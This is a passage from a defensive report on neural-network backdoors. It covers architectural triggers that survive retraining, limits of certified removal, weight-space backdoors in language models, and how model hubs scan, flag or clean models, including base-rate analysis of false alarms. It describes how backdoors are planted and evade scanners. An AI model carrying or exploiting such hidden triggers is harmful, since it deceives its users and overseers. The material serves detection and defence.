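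No method of this kind can work for every function. If the correct answers follow no pattern, the answer for one input can't be inferred from the answers for others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that, in that case, querying the suspect model gives the defender no real advantage over collecting new labelled examples, so removal takes about as much work as retraining.

### Backdoors in the network's structure

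A defender who retrains from scratch on clean data may still be using the attacker's code to define the network. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in such code by adding a connection from the input image to a late layer. When the image contains a small checkerboard of black and white pixels, the connection adds large values to that layer's activations. The connection has no trainable weights, so training can't change it directly.

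One experiment compared an architectural backdoor with a BadNets backdoor and one made by editing weights directly. For each attack, the defender took a network trained on CIFAR-10, reset all its weights and trained it to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities. The trigger then had no more effect on the two networks whose backdoors had been in the weights than on a clean network. In the network with the architectural backdoor, the trigger still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, and in one example the network identified every triggered face as Will Smith.

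With this design, the attacker can't choose which wrong label the disturbance produces, because that depends on the retrained weights. Much of the damage would therefore show up in robust accuracy but not in the attack success rate (ASR). The detector must also rarely respond to ordinary images, because if it often does so during training, the other weights can learn to compensate.

No method that only trains the weights, including plain fine-tuning, D3 and SEAM, is guaranteed to remove a backdoor built into the network's architecture. But the defender can look for the backdoor in the code. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any network in which a path with no trainable weights runs directly from input to output. The defender could also build the network from a trusted definition and load only the suspect model's weights, which would leave out the extra connection. Inspection is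 harder for networks designed by automated search, which often have irregular structures. Repairs are also hard to test. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* found no mainstream benchmark with detailed labels for backdoors of this kind.

### What a defender can certify

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a much stricter standard for removal than a low ASR. Under their standard, a repair is secure if its result would be practically the same whichever accurate model the attacker had supplied. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The repaired model is accurate on average and the attacker has almost no influence over its mistakes, but individual answers can still be wrong.

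Randomised smoothing gives a more limited guarantee for a wider range of models. The defender runs the model on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and averages the answers. If the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, it can hardly affect the average. The defender must therefore know how large a trigger can be, and stronger noise reduces accuracy.

Smoothing guarantees that similar inputs get similar answers, but not that those answers are right. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker can make the model wrong on a chosen input and on everything close to it. Smoothing would then reliably return the same wrong answer.

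A company could also certify the training by giving its client a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, which the client could supply. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a client who relies on the company to choose the method or whose data contains poisoned examples.

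Some certificates rule out only one kind of harm. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes backdoors that let one user read or control other users' answers when a server processes their requests together. It also presents an analysis of the network's structure that can prove that the requests don't affect each other. The proof doesn't cover a trigger in a user's own request.

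### What this means for ordinary repairs

These results do not show that practical repairs fail against ordinary data poisoning. The constructions above require the attacker to choose the weights, the random numbers or the network's structure, which an attacker who only alters the data can't do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think data poisoning is unlikely to be undetectable, because existing defences find statistical traces of it.

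The results rule out a universal guarantee. No set of efficient tests can rule out a backdoor in every model from an untrusted trainer, and no amount of fine-tuning can remove every backdoor. Theory about practical repairs doesn't provide a guarantee either. For example, Zhu, Hu and colleagues derived an alignment condition for BI-BAU that is necessary for complete unlearning, but they don't show that it is sufficient.

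How much this matters depends on whom the defender distrusts. If an honest developer trained the model on data from the web, the main risk is poisoned data, and test results for repair methods are relevant evidence. If the developer may be hostile and skilled in cryptography, good test results can't establish that the model has no backdoor. The defender would then need to train a new model with trusted code, data and random numbers.

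## Why a model-hosting platform may choose not to clean models

Someone who repairs a single suspect model can judge whether the protection is worth some lost accuracy. A platform that hosts or sells other people's models has to make that choice for everyone who uses them. It could clean every model, clean only those that a detector flags, or leave the weights alone and warn users. It also has many more models to consider. Hugging Face, one of the most popular sites for sharing models, hosted about 2.1 million of them in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026).

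Hugging Face and Microsoft have both described how they scan models, but those descriptions don't discuss repairing weights. They do document some concerns that are also reasons not to repair weights, including uploaders' control over their files and false alarms. Lost accuracy, missing clean data and misleading labels are further reasons, but these are inferred from how repairs work.

### What platforms scan for now

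Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shared model can be dangerous. The files may contain malicious code that attacks the user's computer, or the weights may contain a backdoor that changes the model's answers. Platforms mostly scan for malicious code.

Siddiq and colleagues compared five model hubs and found broad automated scanning only at Hugging Face. It checks each upload for known malware, for passwords and keys accidentally left in the files, and for dangerous instructions in pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions by hand. ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub document no automated scanning.

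Hugging Face doesn't repair infected files. According to its *Malware Scanning*, the site warns users about an unsafe file and advises the owner to remove it. The company also says it removes models that breach its policies, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, went further by running the models. Their tool loads a model, gives it an artificial input of the right type, and records the operating system calls it makes, such as those to open a file or a network connection. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One, which gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer, had been downloaded 108 times by the time they detected it.

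A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor would pass all these checks. It makes the same requests to the operating system whether it outputs "stop" or "speed limit", and an artificial input is unlikely to contain the trigger. Scanning for code would also miss the backdoor, because it is in the model's weights. For the same reason, a model can contain a backdoor even when it is stored in the Safetensors format, which was designed to hold weights without executable code.

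Platforms may also use "backdoor" to mean something other than behaviour learned in training. Microsoft lists "backdoor detection" among its checks for Azure AI Foundry, its catalogue of hosted models, but describes this as a search for signs such as arbitrary code execution and network calls. It also checks models' layers and weights for tampering or corruption, but doesn't say whether this would catch a backdoor learned in training. It runs these scans only on its highest-visibility models.

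Backdoors in a model's weights are a practical concern for platforms because small edits to a capable model can plant one, as Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes.

### Most repairs would be unnecessary

Suppose a platform hosts a million models, of which 100 have backdoors. Its detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones. These figures are invented because nobody knows how common backdoors are on model hubs.

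The detector flags 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 19,998 (2%) of the 999,900 models without backdoors, so only 0.47% of the 20,093 flagged models need repair. Cleaning every model would also cover the five backdoored models that the detector misses, but it would alter all 999,900 sound ones.

In general, if π is the share of models with backdoors, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then

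$$\text{share of flagged models with a backdoor} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The result depends heavily on both π and f. The table keeps s at 95%.

| Backdoored models per million | False-alarm rate | Backdoored models flagged | Sound models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 19,998 | 0.47% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |

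If backdoors were a hundred times more common, about a third of the repairs would be needed. At the original rate, half of the repairs would be needed only if the platform's detector raised about one false alarm per 10,000 models without backdoors. Showing that a detector's false alarm rate is this low would require testing it on about 30,000 such models without a single false alarm.

Published detectors are far from that standard. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small language model hundreds of times, with and without a backdoor. A script compared each result with the base model and listed the tokens that the change in weights affected most. A large language model then read this list and a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 models with the main backdoor and 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). At these rates,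 the invented platform would get about 85 correct flags and 21,900 false alarms.

The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A platform that repaired every model with either label would have repaired all 22. Repairing only those labelled "backdoored" would have avoided false alarms in this test, but a detector with a false-alarm rate as high as 16% could still raise none on 17 clean models by chance.

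A platform could run a second check on the flagged models. If the second detector had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, 90 backdoored and 400 sound models would remain, so about 18% of the models repaired would have backdoors. Real detectors probably make related mistakes, because both may flag the same unusual but harmless model.

Repairing a model could still be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to have a backdoor. In the original example, the platform makes about 210 unnecessary repairs for each needed one, so an active backdoor would have to do more than 210 times as much harm as the accuracy lost in one repair. That is easy to imagine for an agent with access to a company's files. If only half of the repairs work, the backdoor has to be about 420 times as harmful. The accuracy loss is also hard to predict, since it ranges from almost nothing to a ruined model. Because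 repairs would reduce accuracy for many users to protect a few, the platform has good reason to look for a response that does less harm to the others.

### Clean data for every task

Repairing a model requires trusted examples of its task. The uploader may have them, but the platform often doesn't. Ali and Case found that descriptions of models are often incomplete or missing, so a platform may not even know what kind of input a model expects. This makes a shortage of suitable clean data likely, although no platform appears to have given it as a reason for not cleaning models.

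Getting clean data is less of a problem for popular models. Many of them are versions of a few well-known base models, and a platform could collect one clean dataset for each common task. Some repairs for language models use only a few hundred ordinary prompts. But repairing a classifier for one factory's products or one hospital's scans takes examples that perhaps only its owner has, and using the wrong kind of image can substantially reduce its accuracy.

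### What changes when the platform edits the weights

Users can check that they have the right file by computing its checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Even a perfect repair would change the checksum, so users could not tell the repair from tampering unless the platform published the new checksum. The accuracy the uploader reported would no longer apply to the hosted model, and researchers would need the old version to repeat earlier experiments.

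A platform's terms can prevent it from cleaning the models it hosts. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service*, only the uploader or members of the uploader's organisation can change a public repository. The company could rewrite its terms, but uploaders might object to changes to their work. Some hidden behaviours, such as watermarks, are there on purpose, and cleaning could destroy them.

Repairing the original model also doesn't repair versions already made from it. Siddiq and colleagues note that other people often make thousands of versions of a major release, including fine-tuned and compressed ones. A backdoor may already have spread to these by the time the platform finds it.

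Most of these objections apply only if the platform replaces the original model. A separate cleaned copy would have its own checksum and reported accuracy, and the uploader's repository would stay unchanged. The platform would still need permission under the model's licence.

### Computing time

Siddiq and colleagues say that thousands of new models a day make manual review impractical at Hugging Face. They document the scale, but its effect on the cost of repair is an inference.

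Abad and colleagues' runs took an hour and a half on average. At that rate, cleaning a million models would take about 170 years of machine time. Cleaning only the 20,093 flagged models would take about three and a half years, or roughly a month on 40 machines. Large language models would take much longer than the image classifiers in those experiments, and the platform would have to repeat the work for new versions.

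Computing time is a strong reason not to clean every model, but a weaker reason not to clean only those a detector flags. The detector must also be fast, because it has to run on every model the platform hosts. Ali and Case's scan took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, but a search for triggers can take hours.

### What a "cleaned" label would tell users

Users might take "cleaned" to mean that a model has no backdoor. A platform can't promise that, because a repaired model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still regain its backdoor after a little retraining.

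A hosting platform's safety labels can mislead users. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues uploaded files with working exploits to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. Hugging Face labeled two of them "Safe" because they used a format that none of its scanners supported. In the same study, 39 of 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models said that a hub with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable using shared models.

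The survey was small and did not cover cleaned models, so it supports the worry only indirectly. A more specific label would help, though some users would still look only at the word "cleaned". The label could list the repair method, the triggers tested and the change in accuracy, with a warning that other backdoors may remain.

### The case for offering a cleaned copy

When a platform leaves repairs to its users, they often don't get done, because most people who download a model can't do them. These users may lack clean data, computing power or the knowledge to choose a method, and many run the model through an application without handling its weights.

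If 10,000 people use a model, one careful repair by the platform could replace thousands of separate attempts. The platform is also in a better position to test the result. Several tests for a residual backdoor need a clean model of the same design for comparison, and a large hub probably hosts many candidates, as well as the suspect model's base model.

The platform could host the cleaned copy beside the original and show scores for both, so that only users who chose the cleaned copy would have to accept the accuracy loss. Someone who sorts holiday photographs might prefer the original, while a company that checks identity documents might choose the cleaned copy.

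Publishing cleaned models would give attackers a way to refine their backdoors. An attacker could upload a backdoored model, download the cleaned version and check whether the trigger still worked. Ali and Case already assume that attackers test files against scanners before publishing them. The platform could limit this by cleaning only models with many users, which would also save computing time.

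A platform that is confident a model has a backdoor may not need to clean it. When someone has uploaded a tampered version of a well-known model, removing that version and directing users to the original is safer than repairing it. Cleaning is most useful when the model would be hard to replace.

### Scanning, records and warnings

A platform can look for backdoors in a model without changing it. Microsoft's scanner for language models first prompts a model in a way that tends to make it repeat memorised training text, which in a backdoored model often includes examples used to poison it. The scanner then ranks pieces of this text as possible triggers by how strongly they affect the model's attention and how predictable they make its answers.

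The scanner needs to run the model but not train it. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms, though it does not give a rate in its announcement. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and less well on those with varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

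A suspected trigger is more useful than a score alone, because other people can add it to ordinary prompts and check how the model responds. This test would help identify false alarms before anyone altered the weights. It wouldn't be conclusive, since odd phrases can also make a clean model behave strangely.

Provenance records show where a model came from and who has changed it since. They are especially useful when an attacker has edited a trusted model after its release. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos as saying that reliably detecting such edits requires the original weights. Microsoft recommends comparing each new version with its claimed base model.

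Such records can't show that the original was safe. If a developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, every record could be accurate and the model would still have a backdoor. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* makes a similar point about digital signatures, which guarantee a file's origin but not its safety.

Adding a warning to a model takes little work, and a platform can withdraw one that turns out to be wrong. But a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would put warnings on 19,998 models without backdoors in the example, which could harm their uploaders and teach users to ignore the warnings. Platforms already get false alarms when they scan for malicious code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that its partner JFrog built its scanner to reduce false positives, because code inside a model file isn't always malicious. Even so, Digregorio and colleagues found that the scanner marked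 harmless models as unsafe.

### Repair by the user

The user knows what the model is for and may have examples from the real task, so they can measure the accuracy loss that matters to them. A failed repair also affects only their own copy. Hugging Face has made users responsible for checking whether a file is safe, according to older documentation quoted by Protect AI, a company that sells model scanning.

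Recognising a backdoor can require knowing what the model is meant to do. The main backdoor in Bulut's experiment made a model write code that sent web requests to a different address. The reviewing model flagged 40 of the 47 models, but only 1 when this change was described to it as intended. A company moving its services to a new address might want this behaviour, and a platform without the description couldn't distinguish it from a backdoor.

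Bulut's method also has limits. It found none of 48 backdoors in adapters from the weights alone, but it found 41 when the reviewing model was given the changes the adapters made to the base model's predictions on six example tasks. The method requires a base model the user trusts, and Bulut did not test it against attackers who know how it works.

For a large public hub, the most defensible policy is probably to scan widely, keep good records, and warn about or remove models when the evidence is strong. Cleaned copies make sense for a few popular models that are hard to replace. A company that sells a short, curated catalogue has less reason to skip cleaning, because it can gather clean data and test each model closely.

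### Services that train models for customers

Unlike a hub, a training service usually gets the data and a description of the task from the customer, so it doesn't have to guess what the model should do. The model has no public version that other people depend on, and the customer can decide whether to accept a loss of accuracy. If the service finds poisoned examples in the data, it can remove them and train again, which may be better than repairing the finished model.

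The difficulty is that the service itself may have planted the backdoor. Asking it to clean the model would then be pointless, and the customer would need an independent check. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, propose giving the same job to two unrelated providers and comparing the results. Their method has two main steps:

1. Search for a pattern that strongly changes a model's output and makes the two models' internal features differ as much as possible. A backdoor in only one of the models should produce such a difference.
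2. Fine-tune the suspect model and see how its response to the pattern changes, to help distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary adversarial example.

The customer has to pay for training twice, and the method assumes that the providers don't know how the check works. It could also miss a backdoor that came from the customer's own data, because both providers would train on the same poisoned examples.
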